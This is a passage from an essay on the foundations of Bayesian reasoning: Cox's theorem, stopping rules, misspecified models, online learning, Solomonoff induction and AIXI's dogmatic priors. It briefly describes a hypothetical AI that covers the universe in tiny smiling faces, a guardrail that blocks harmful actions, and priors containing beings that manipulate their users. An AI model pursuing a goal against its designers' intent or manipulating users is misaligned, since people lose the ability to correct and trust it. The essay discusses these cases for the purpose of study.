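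Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed that the equation holds for all values. In a mailing-list message of May 1999, Halpern conceded the point with some embarrassment but stood by his results. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), Halpern argues that the extra assumption makes the theorem less persuasive, because it is strong and the only reason to accept it is that it holds for some values. He also gives repaired versions of the theorem. One requires the reasoner to be able to form beliefs about extra events such as coin tosses, which fill the gaps between the values. Another requires the same F to work across a large family of situations. All the versions he knew of exclude a reasoner whose beliefs come in only a few grades, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely".

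A commenter raised the counterexample under Steinhardt's essay, and LessWrong users have usually replied that it is a technicality that better-chosen assumptions remove. That reply is fair for an ideal reasoner, since anyone who considers every computer program has beliefs about sequences of coin tosses of any length. Halpern's more damaging remark concerns a premise that the repairs keep, that every belief is a single number. This premise implies that of any two statements, either one is more credible or they are equally credible. Someone with no idea how to compare the chances of a coup in one country and an earthquake in another may reasonably refuse to rank them, and theories that use a credal set allow this.

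### The stopping-rule dispute

*Beautiful Probability* opens with a story from Jaynes about two medical researchers who test the same treatment. One decided in advance to treat exactly 100 patients. The other had staked his reputation on the treatment and decided to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both stopped after 100 patients with 70 cures. Jaynes asked whether their results should lead to different conclusions.

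Many statisticians would say yes. Frequentists, the dominant school of the twentieth century, judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions. If the true cure rate is 60%, the chance that the planner sees 70 or more cures is about 2.5%, below the customary threshold of 5%. The same calculation is wrong for the enthusiast, who could keep checking and stop at a favourable moment. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and his colleagues calculated how such checking affects a test that has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance rises to 8% with two equally spaced looks at the data, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. With no limit on the number of patients, a false positive is eventually certain.

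The Bayesian answer is that the enthusiast's intentions make no difference. If the cure rate is p, the probability of his exact sequence of results is p^70 × (1 − p)^30, and the planner's is the same. His rule determined only whether to treat another patient, and it did so from results that everyone can now see. The probability of the data at a rate of 70%, divided by their probability at 60%, is therefore the same in both cases:

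(0.7 / 0.6)^70 × (0.3 / 0.4)^30 ≈ 8.7

This number is the likelihood ratio. A reader who thought the two rates equally probable should now assign a probability of about 0.9 to the 70% rate, whichever researcher sent the report.

There is a limit to how often the enthusiast can mislead a Bayesian. Each cure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 7/6 and each failure multiplies it by 3/4. If the true cure rate is 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 7/6 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game. If the gambler quits on reaching k dollars, he still can't average more than the dollar he started with, so his chance of ever reaching k dollars is at most 1/k. An enthusiast who waits for a ratio of 20 will therefore fail at least 95% of the time when the treatment's cure rate is no better than 60%, even with an endless supply of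 patients. The French mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939.

The guarantee holds only if the competing hypothesis was fixed before the data came in. The calculation above used 70%, which was the rate the patients turned out to have. A Bayesian who knows only that the new rate may be higher has to spread the prior over the possible rates. Spreading it evenly from 60% to 100% lowers the ratio to 2.4, and spreading it evenly from 0 to 100% lowers it to 0.99. With the second prior, the data that passed the planner's test at 2.5% are no evidence against a rate of 60%.

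| Method | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test at 5% | If the rate is 60%, the test rejects it at most 5% of the time | The calculation takes account of the stopping rule |
| Likelihood ratio | If the rate is 60%, the ratio ever reaches k with probability at most 1/k | The rival hypothesis, or the prior over rivals, is fixed in advance |
| Posterior probability | Of hypotheses that get a probability of 90%, about 90% are true | The prior matches how often such hypotheses are true |

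All three also depend on a correct model of the patients, for instance that one patient's recovery doesn't affect another's.

Several readers who commented on *Beautiful Probability* suspected that a researcher with a stake in the outcome would bend the procedure, and one pointed out that if only successful trials get published, many failures may go unseen. A Bayesian can accept both points, because they affect the probability of receiving the report and so belong in the calculation. Another reader noticed that the stopping rule does matter if the researcher stopped because of private knowledge about the treatment, since the decision to stop then carries information that isn't in the data. One commenter wondered whether frequentist tests might work better in medicine because they penalize people who argue cleverly for a conclusion they have already chosen. Since editors can't inspect an author's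 prior, that is a good reason for a journal to insist on error rates, but it doesn't count against an ideal reasoner, which has no such bias to guard against.

### Models that everyone knows are false

A harder objection came from Andrew Gelman, one of the best-known Bayesian statisticians, and Cosma Shalizi, who is not a Bayesian. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) accepts Bayesian methods but rejects the usual philosophy, in which scientists list the candidate models and the evidence raises the probability of some and lowers that of others until the true one wins. Gelman and Shalizi point out that in social science every model on the list is known to be false, so a statistician's honest prior for the whole list is zero.

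Their own practice looks different. To study income and voting in the United States, Gelman and his colleagues fitted a model in which some states lean more Republican than others but income has the same effect everywhere. Plots of the fitted curves against the survey data showed that the assumption about income was wrong. The team then let the effect vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters is much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. They used conditioning to fit each model, but they made the discovery because they checked the first model against the data.

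Gelman and Shalizi recommend doing this systematically. The statistician uses the fitted model to simulate new data sets of the same size and compares them with the real one. If the real data look unlike anything the model produces, the model has failed in a specific way that suggests how to change it. This check can expose a failure before anyone has thought of a better model, whereas Bayes' rule can only move probability between hypotheses already on the list. Gelman and Shalizi also distrust comparing whole models by probability, because parts of the prior that hardly affect the estimates within a model can greatly change the result, as the spread of the prior did with the 70 cures.

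They describe exactly what conditioning does when every hypothesis is false. For each hypothesis θ, let d(θ) be the average amount per observation by which its logarithmic score falls short of the true distribution's score, and let d* be the smallest such shortfall on the list. After n observations, the probability of θ is roughly proportional to

prior(θ) × e^(−n(d(θ) − d*))

The probability therefore concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest shortfall. Those hypotheses may not be accurate about what the scientist wants to know. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that if two hypotheses tie, the probability can swing between them forever. This happened in the earlier example of the fair coin, where the hypotheses of 70% and 30% heads each fall short by about 0.13 bits per toss.

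A defender of the ideal can say that the list of hypotheses was too short. Gelman and Shalizi reply that there are always models nobody has thought of, and that adding "none of the above" doesn't help because it assigns no definite probability to the data. Yudkowsky suggested a different safeguard in his comments on Steinhardt's essay. If even the best hypothesis scores far below what it predicts for itself, he argued, something is wrong with the data or the experiment. This works well for the coin. Under either hypothesis, the expected total score over 100 tosses is about −88 bits, give or take 6. With 50 heads the actual score is −113, so both hypotheses are doubtful. But this is a model check of the kind Gelman and Shalizi want. It compares a hypothesis with the data directly, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to do next.

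How far the objection applies depends on realizability, which means that the true process is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. A reasoner that takes the universal prior as its default considers every computable process, so if the world is computable, an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power has no need to check its model. A reasoner that is smaller than its world can't consider every such process and is in much the same position as the social scientists. Model checking has gaps too. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman himself considers his philosophy underdeveloped.

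### When more data don't help

Bayesians often take comfort in a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. It shows that, under mild conditions, a reasoner who updates by conditioning will reach the truth with prior probability one. As Gelman and Shalizi point out, this only means that the reasoner is sure of success beforehand. The cases where conditioning fails have a prior probability of zero, but the actual world may be one of them.

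In 1986 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that Bayesian reasoning can fail in an ordinary-looking problem even when the prior doesn't exclude the truth. A reasoner repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, knowing only that the distribution of the errors is symmetric. Diaconis and Freedman gave the reasoner a widely used type of prior over all such distributions. For some true distributions, the reasoner's probability concentrates around wrong values of the quantity, however many measurements it makes. The prior gave some probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution but zero to the true distribution itself, which is unavoidable for most members of such a large family.

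Following Jaynes, Yudkowsky answered a different puzzle about infinite sets by arguing that such paradoxes come from mishandling limits. That helps only partly here. If the reasoner replaces the infinite family with a finite list containing the truth, conditioning eventually finds it, but there is no general rule for how long this takes. The universal prior avoids the problem for computable sources because it gives each of them a positive weight, so Solomonoff's bound on the total error applies. The objection is therefore serious for statisticians who use priors over infinite families, but for an ideal reasoner only if the true source isn't computable.

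Peter Grünwald and John Langford found a different failure in 2007. Their reasoner has to sort cases into two classes and has an infinite list of classifiers, each with a positive prior. It turns each classifier into a probabilistic hypothesis by assuming that the classifier is equally likely to err on every case. They constructed a problem in which some cases are easy and others are hard, and the Bayesian keeps making more mistakes than the best classifier on its list, no matter how much data it gets. Gelman and Shalizi cite the result as evidence that the hypotheses favoured by conditioning may not even predict best. Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen later found similar behaviour in linear regression when the amount of noise varies from case to case but is constant in the model. Their remedy was to slow learning by raising the probability of the data to a power below one before applying Bayes'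 rule.

Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that he would change his mind if shown a case in which the rules give the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. Grünwald's examples don't meet that test, because a reasoner whose hypotheses are all false doesn't have well-calibrated prior knowledge. But the test protects the ideal from such examples by assuming this knowledge, which is the hardest thing to get.

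### Guarantees without a true hypothesis

In 2012 Steinhardt had posted a more conciliatory essay on LessWrong, which treated Bayesian and frequentist methods as tools to use where they fit. The 2014 essay was deliberately one-sided. He wrote that two years earlier he had been convinced that Bayesian methods were superior, and that he wanted others to experience losing that certainty.

His main exhibit was online learning, a branch of machine learning theory. Suppose a gambler bets on horse races after hearing from a billion advisers, whose tips may be good, bad or coordinated. The gambler gives every adviser the same weight at first and picks one to follow at random, in proportion to the weights. After each race, the gambler shrinks an adviser's weight according to how much that adviser's bet lost. If there are N advisers and T races, and the loss per race is between 0 and 1, the gambler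 can expect to lose at most

√(½ × T × ln N)

more than the best adviser in hindsight. For a billion advisers and 10,000 races, this is about 322, or 0.03 per race. The result requires no assumption about how the races come out. They may be random, or someone may be fixing them to hurt the gambler. Steinhardt contrasted this with the usual Bayesian guarantee, which is that no method does better on average if the prior really did generate the data. He considered that assumption almost always false.

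He also described a version that competes with every Turing machine and doesn't assume that the data are computable. He noted that the method is ordinary Bayesian updating when the score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The inequality behind Solomonoff's bound holds for every hypothesis on the list, true or false, so Bayesian updating also has a worst-case guarantee. That guarantee covers only the logarithmic score, so Grünwald and Langford's reasoner could score well and still make too many mistakes.

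Gelman and Shalizi had already identified the weakness of such results. The results guarantee that, in hindsight, the reasoner will have done almost as well as the best hypothesis on its list, but they don't show how it will do on cases it hasn't seen yet. If every hypothesis on the list predicts badly, the reasoner will too.

Yudkowsky's main reply to Steinhardt was that Bayesianism is a background theory, not a set of algorithms, and that when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. One commenter, who worked on causal inference, pointed to an algorithm for discovering causal structure that works even though nobody knew how to write down the likelihood for some of the cases it handles. The commenter couldn't see what a Bayesian explanation would add, but didn't claim that none exists. According to the complete class theorem, for any non-Bayesian rule, some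 Bayesian rule does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt argued that this doesn't identify a good prior, and that many Bayesian rules are terrible. His objection applies even to Bayesianism as a background theory, because a theory that permits every prior gives no basis for choosing among them.

The exchange then turned to AI. Yudkowsky described a system that seeks to produce smiles and has always done so by making people happy. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the universe in tiny smiling faces, so a guarantee based on its past behaviour would have been worthless. He preferred a system that is uncertain about what people want and asks its programmers when the answer matters. Steinhardt thought that online learning could do something similar, by giving the system a "query programmer" action with a small fixed penalty. But he also argued that Bayes' rule doesn't solve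 the underlying problem. For any program that describes the world so far, there is another, not much longer, that agrees with it until the next decision and then makes that decision disastrous. A Bayesian gives the second program a low prior, which Steinhardt thought draws attention away from the question of which assumptions about the world are safe to make.

### Bayesian ideals and present-day AI

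Later critics on LessWrong have judged the Bayesian ideal by its results. A participant in the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* says that frequentists have won completely in machine learning, where neural networks output probabilities but hardly anyone trains them by Bayesian methods. The essay *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues that statisticians mostly make discoveries by looking for techniques that work, and that searching for the Bayesian explanation has not been productive.

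Some evidence from inside the networks supports the other side. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict symbols from a simple process with hidden states. An ideal observer of that process would use Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the hidden states after each symbol. They found they could read those probabilities off the network's internal activity with a linear formula, although nobody had programmed the rule into it. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that a successful method will approximate the law. But the process was tiny and fully known, and training scored the network's predictions with the logarithmic score, for which Bayesian updating is the best policy.

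Others want to build the Bayesian ideal into AI systems deliberately. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a guardrail that tracks the probabilities of many theories of the world and blocks an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts serious harm. Their mathematics includes the argument that limits the enthusiast. If the true theory is among those considered, the chance that its probability ever falls below one hundredth of its prior is at most 1 in 100, so a system cautious enough to keep considering unlikely theories will probably never discard it. This result does not protect against harms that only a theory left out of the set would predict.

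## The universal prior as an answer to Hume, and the philosophers' objections

When LessWrong users needed a principle for choosing a prior, they usually turned to the universal prior. Its supporters saw it as an exact version of Occam's razor, and the boldest of them thought it solved Hume's problem. Philosophers objected, as did Dai and eventually Hutter himself.

### A formula for Occam's razor

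Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, but people disagree about what is simple. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Occam's Razor* discusses the joke that witchcraft by a neighbour is the simplest explanation of anything. That explanation sounds simple only because listeners already know what a witch is. "Thor is angry" is a shorter explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but a program that simulates the equations would be far shorter than one that simulates an angry mind.

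Measuring simplicity in bits also allows it to be weighed against fit to the data. A hypothesis whose program is 10 bits longer than its rival's starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The two become equally probable once the data are about a thousand times as probable under the longer hypothesis as under its rival.

In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, written in 2015, Yudkowsky (2021) applies this measure to an old dispute. When astronomers first suggested that some hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies, he says, others invoked Occam's razor against the idea because it multiplied the number of stars. But a program that generates stars needn't be longer to generate more of them. He makes the same reply to people who reject the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics because it has too many worlds.

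He also claims that the total logarithmic score of Solomonoff induction can never fall more than 600 million bits behind a baby's, if a program of that length (75 megabytes) could hold everything that evolution built into the baby's brain. The bound holds because that program would be on Solomonoff's list. Uncompressed video delivers 600 million bits in about 0.15 seconds.

Rathmanner and Hutter go further and argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of inductive reasoning in the sense in which classical logic solves that of deductive reasoning. Part of their answer to Hume is a bound on future errors. After n observations x, the expected total of future errors is at most

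(K(μ | x) + K(n)) × ln 2

up to an additive constant. Here K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities of the source μ when it can read x. If a source repeats one picture of a million bits, the bound is large before the first copy and tiny afterwards, because the program then only has to repeat what it has read. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the bound doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. It includes a term for how much they differ. However, nobody can work out that term without knowing μ, so a reasoner who has seen the picture once can't use the bound to find out whether it will appear again.

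### Which machine?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since V is universal, there is a string t that makes it imitate U, so that V gives the same output for t followed by p as U gives for p alone. The shortest program for x on V is therefore at most ℓ(t) bits longer than the shortest one on U:

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + ℓ(t)

Swapping the machines gives a similar bound in the other direction, so the two measures differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x. This result is called the invariance theorem.

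That constant can easily outweigh real data. In the trial where 70 of 100 patients recovered, the results favoured a cure rate of 70% over one of 60% by 8.7 to 1, or about 3 bits. On a machine where the 70% hypothesis takes 4 more bits to write than the 60% one, the prior outweighs the whole trial. If translating between two machines takes 500 bits each way, or about 60 typed characters, the difference in length between two hypotheses can change by up to 1,000 bits from one machine to the other. When the true rate is 70%, each patient contributes about 0.03 bits of evidence on average, so overcoming a change that large could take about 32,000 patients.

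Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. They argue that if the reasoner starts with all of science as its data, the choice will hardly affect its predictions. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg objects in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) that, although the complexities per symbol converge for two fixed machines as the data grow, someone who picks the machines after fixing the data can make the difference as large as they like. For any prediction about what comes next, some universal machine favours it, however much science the data contain.

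Yudkowsky answers that anyone who exploits this freedom has to do so openly. He imagines someone who insists that a source produces 1s with a probability of 99%, although only half of its symbols are 1s. On this person's machine, the 99% hypothesis takes one bit to encode, while a rule that estimates the frequency from the data takes 200. Each 1 roughly doubles the odds in favour of the 99% hypothesis and each 0 divides them by about 50, so the better rule overtakes it after about 100 symbols. To delay this, the person needs a machine on which every good rival is enormously long. Even if the rivals take two billion bits, the 99% hypothesis stays ahead for less than a year when 60 symbols arrive every second.

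This is a good reply to a crank, who would have to defend an absurd machine in public. But it relies on people's sense of which machines are absurd, and the universal prior was meant to make that sense exact. Yudkowsky concedes that logic alone won't supply absolutely objective priors. He suggests preferring machines that someone could build from a few physical parts, which is sensible but depends on what people have already learned about physics.

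### An agent that never finds out

A predictor recovers from a bad choice of machine after a limited number of errors, but an agent may never recover. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They use what they call a dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however foolish.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its average reward, with later cycles counting for less. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture of environments and add one more. This environment behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy, but after any other action it gives no reward forever. They give it a weight of 1/2 and multiply all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the result is a universal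 prior.

As long as AIXI follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so the odds between them never change. With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment keeps a probability of about 0.99. Suppose AIXI's task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the policy gets every third bit right.

| | Punishing environment (probability 0.99) | Ordinary mixture (probability 0.01) | Expected value |
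|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the policy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Do anything else | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |

AIXI keeps following the policy, although it could do better by tossing a coin. It would try something else only if it expected the policy to earn less than about 0.01.

The machine behind this prior can be quite close to an ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's figures, imitating the ordinary machine on the bad machine takes only 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. Imitating the bad machine on the ordinary one mostly requires describing the policy and the ordinary machine, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't carry over to agents, because a predictor would overcome a 7-bit handicap after a few informative observations, but AIXI never takes the action that would produce them.

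This undermines a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, the average reward an agent earns over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same universal machine as the agent. But with a dogmatic prior, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses a different machine. Conversely, every computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores almost as well as possible on some test.

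Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal also means very little, because every policy is Pareto optimal. A policy fails to be Pareto optimal only if some rival never does worse and sometimes does better. But for any policy and any rival, there is a history after which they choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse in that environment, so no rival meets the condition.

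Readers on LessWrong praised Hutter for publishing a result that undermined so much of his own work. Some saw no problem, arguing that an agent that believes it may be in hell is right to be careful. One commenter replied with the example of an AIXI that only outputs "I am stupid", and concluded that a universal prior isn't good enough for making decisions. Another proposed a training phase in which operators force the agent to explore. The first commenter objected that no safe training could correct a prior that expects wonderful things to happen if someone blows up the Sun. Several people expected that using an ordinary programming language would avoid the problem, but they had no proof.

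Leike and Hutter discuss an agent with an added rule for exploration. Whichever machine defines its prior, in the long run this agent does almost as well on average as the best policy from its current situation. But it must take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous, and it may end up in a situation that no policy can escape. They also cite Markus Müller's failed attempt to find a natural machine. He let universal machines simulate one another at random and looked for a stable distribution over them, but none exists.

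Their theorems show that having a universal prior isn't enough to establish that AIXI would behave well. But they use priors that they themselves call unnatural, so the theorems don't show that AIXI would misbehave on a sensible machine.

### Putnam's sequence

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg presents the argument, a universal method should eventually learn every pattern that a computer can generate, and a computer should be able to carry out the method. Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions.

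For any computable predictor, there is a binary sequence on which it never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2. Each symbol in the sequence is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, given the previous symbols, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor.

For example, after s ones among n symbols, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next symbol is 1. This probability begins at 1/2, so the sequence starts with 0. The rule then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the next symbol is 1. The probability of a 1 is now 1/2 again, so the sequence repeats 01 forever. A more sophisticated predictor would predict this pattern, but the same recipe produces another sequence that defeats it.

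Solomonoff induction avoids the problem only by being uncomputable. A computer can approximate the universal prior from below, but Sterkenburg shows that it can't approximate the prior's predictions in the same way. A prediction is the weight of the data with the next symbol added, divided by the weight of the data alone. The computer's estimates of both weights rise as it finds more programs, so their ratio can move either way.

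He also proves this directly. If a computer could approximate the predictions from below, it could extend a sequence with 1s until the approximate probability of another 1 passed one half, add a 0, and start again. The result would be a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s to which the predictor gave a probability below one half, which contradicts Solomonoff's guarantee. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues this line of work with further limits on computable inductive logics.

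Yudkowsky defends uncomputable ideals by comparing them with chess. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had enough computing power, and Yudkowsky thinks Solomonoff made similar progress on induction. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue pointed out that Shannon also explained how a real machine could play reasonably well, and that perfect chess takes a finite amount of work while Solomonoff induction needs infinitely many steps. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this last difference unimportant in practice, since nobody can carry out either calculation.

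In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth combined the problems of uncomputability and machine dependence into a dilemma. Defenders of the universal prior answer the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and they answer the charge of uncomputability by saying that people can use a computable approximation. But different computable approximations don't always converge, so defenders can't rely on both answers at once. The dilemma is milder if the true source of the data is among the hypotheses of both approximations, because each will then converge to the truth. But that condition, realizability, is then a substantial assumption again, whereas the universal prior had seemed to make it almost harmless.

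Advice to approximate Solomonoff induction also excludes very little. Sterkenburg observes that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. Which methods the advice excludes therefore depends on these two choices, and Solomonoff's theorem doesn't help with either.

### What simplicity contributes

In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg asks whether the theorem supports a preference for simplicity at all. The post *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction* brought his argument to LessWrong.

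The proof of the error bound requires the true source to have some positive weight w, but w doesn't have to be larger for short programs. In the earlier list of two programs, one printing 0000… and one printing 0101…, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the predictor still learns either sequence if the weights are swapped. Its total logarithmic loss on 0000… rises from 0.32 bits to 2.32, while its loss on 0101… falls by the same amount. A bias towards simplicity therefore helps if simple sources are common and hurts if they are rare, and the theorem doesn't establish which is the case.

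Mathematicians have proved a more general result for infinitely many programs. The universal priors for all the different machines are exactly the weighted mixtures of all the sources that a computer can approximate from below, with any computable choice of positive weights. One can therefore describe the same prior as favouring short programs or as a mixture, with no mention of length. Sterkenburg concludes that the defining feature of Solomonoff's method is the assumption that the data come from a computable source, and that the preference for simplicity adds nothing further to the guarantee.

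Yudkowsky's dialogue contains another argument for the razor. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 100 hypotheses can have a probability of 1% or more, and at most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more. If there are only finitely many hypotheses at each level of complexity, their probabilities must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity grows. The argument is valid, but one character notices that it works for any way of measuring complexity. It also allows a reasoner to treat the billion most complicated theories anyone has written down as the most probable. The dialogue's reply is mostly about who discovered the argument, as an annoyed commenter pointed out.

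Sterkenburg says a justification of the razor would have to give a reason to think that preferring simplicity helps people reach goals such as making fewer errors. The most relevant recent evidence comes from neural networks. In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random and recorded which functions it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated with a standard data-compression method. They suggested that this bias toward simple functions helps explain why networks generalize well, and saw a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant but doubts that the comparison adds anything. The network has one particular bias, which matches one particular compressor, and researchers still have to find out which data that bias suits.

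Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, establish a more exact connection. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by its learning coefficient λ, which equals half the number of parameters in well-behaved models and can be smaller in neural networks. For each computable model that meets some technical conditions, Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that reproduces the probability the model gives to any data, averaged over the prior on its parameters, to within a factor of about 5. The universal prior includes that program, so its total logarithmic loss after n observations exceeds that of the model's best parameter setting by at most about λ log n plus a constant.

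A model with ten ordinary parameters has λ = 5, so after 1,000 observations the λ log n term is about 50 bits. The result gives supporters of the universal prior a link between program length and a kind of simplicity that researchers measure in trained networks. However, the constant includes the length of the model's description on the chosen machine, so the result doesn't help to choose a machine.

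### Worlds that no program describes

Dai thought Solomonoff induction was on the right track, but he argued that it rules out some possibilities that people can take seriously. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a 2012 LessWrong post, he imagined an alien who claims to own a device that no program can imitate. The simplest example is a halting oracle, a box that always correctly answers whether a given program will eventually stop. A person would think the claim very unlikely but not impossible, and might come to believe it after enough correct answers. Solomonoff induction gives the claim a probability of zero because it considers only computable hypotheses.

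Dai argued that the natural response, extending the list to worlds that contain halting oracles, would lead to the same problem at the next level. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. A prior over every world that such a language can describe will therefore give zero probability to a device that decides which of the language's sentences are true.

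Dai also adapted a paradox about short descriptions. For any prior, the phrase "the first object to which this prior gives a probability below some extremely small number" is a short description of an object. A prior that favours everything with a short description should therefore have given that object a higher probability. If both arguments are right, people's informal idea of induction is broader than any formula for it.

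Dai asked in the same post whether Solomonoff induction might still be good enough in practice. It predicts the halting oracle's answers surprisingly well. A computer can reproduce the box's answers about the first million programs if it is given the number of them that stop. It runs them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will run for ever. Writing down that count and the number one million takes about 40 bits, plus a fixed amount of code. Solomonoff induction therefore loses little more than that over a million answers, compared with a million bits for guessing by coin toss. Its mistakes become very rare, even though its hypotheses never include a halting oracle.

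Rathmanner and Hutter reply more generally that if any computable predictor does well in an uncomputable world, Solomonoff induction will too, apart from some extra error that depends on the predictor's length. For example, it can learn a coin's bias even if no program can calculate the exact value, because there are computable numbers arbitrarily close to it. Dai's objection is therefore stronger against the universal prior as an account of what to believe than as a method of prediction. The difference can matter for an agent, because one that gives the oracle no chance of being genuine may refuse to pay what it is worth.

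### The Popperian objection

Followers of Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, some of them writing on LessWrong, made a more radical criticism. Popper agreed with Hume that nothing justifies induction, but he denied that science needs it. On his account, scientists guess at theories and try to refute them. A theory that survives is still a guess, and surviving doesn't make it probable.

Popper also thought that scientists shouldn't look for probable theories. "All planets move in ellipses" implies "Mars moves in an ellipse", so it can't be more probable, but scientists prefer the bolder statement. This counts against a method that always chooses the most probable statement, but Solomonoff induction doesn't do that. Its hypotheses are complete programs that all predict the same data, and conditioning already shifts probability toward the bolder ones when their predictions turn out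 to be right.

Popperians have a better point about where theories come from. Solomonoff induction doesn't have to invent hypotheses, because it already has every program, whereas a scientist has to think of a theory before testing it. Deutsch adds that science seeks explanations, and a program can predict observations without explaining them. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in his dialogue. One character worries that people think in separate, reusable parts, such as the laws of gravity or a model of their mother, rather than in one long program. The other eventually agrees that Solomonoff induction may lead to good reasoning without containing all of it.

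The Popperian account has trouble with decisions. An engineer has to choose between the theory that steel will stay strong and the theory that it will stay strong until Tuesday and then crumble. Every test so far agrees with both. Trusting the first theory because it has survived testing is induction, and the second has survived the same tests. Deutsch would reject the second as a bad explanation, because it includes an exception that nothing accounts for. That is a good reason, but it is still a preference for one unrefuted theory over another, and it has much the same effect as a prior that penalizes extra code.

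### Does the universal prior justify induction?

A better defence against Hume makes no assumption about the world. In the twentieth century the philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will work, and tried to show instead that it will work if any method does. Sterkenburg considers a version of this idea for the universal prior, in which each hypothesis is treated as a method of prediction. The mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a method with weight w by at most log(1/w) on every possible sequence, computable or not.

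Putnam's argument weakens this defence because a mixture of all computable methods isn't computable, so nobody can use it. People can use a mixture of a smaller set of methods, but the guarantee covers only that set. Neither version gives any reason to think that some method will keep working.

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people have no choice but to examine their methods with the minds they already have. He didn't claim that this escaped Hume's circle. He described imaginary beings who expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. When asked why they keep using a method that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before, which is as consistent as justifying induction by its past success.

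The universal prior therefore restates the assumption behind induction precisely. It replaces Hume's vague premise that nature is uniform with the premise that some program describes the source of the data, and the length of that program on a chosen machine limits how much error to expect. This premise is much weaker than what people usually assume when they generalize. If Yudkowsky's beings gave even a tiny weight to every program, a long enough computable history would convert them to induction. But Solomonoff's theorem gives no reason to change one's mind if one starts with equal probabilities for every sequence, as the second reasoner with the urn does.

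## Pascal's mugging and manipulative hypotheses

Under the universal prior, each wild hypothesis starts with a tiny weight and can change a predicted probability by no more than that weight, so a predictor can include such hypotheses with little harm. An agent that acts on the predictions loses this protection. In 2007 Yudkowsky described how a hypothesis with a tiny weight could dominate an agent's decisions if enough was at stake. In 2016 Christiano argued that some of the prior's short programs contain intelligent beings with a motive to manipulate whoever uses the prior.

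### Payoffs that outgrow the penalty

In *Pascal's Mugging*, which appeared on Overcoming Bias in October 2007, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on) with about 7.6 trillion levels, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

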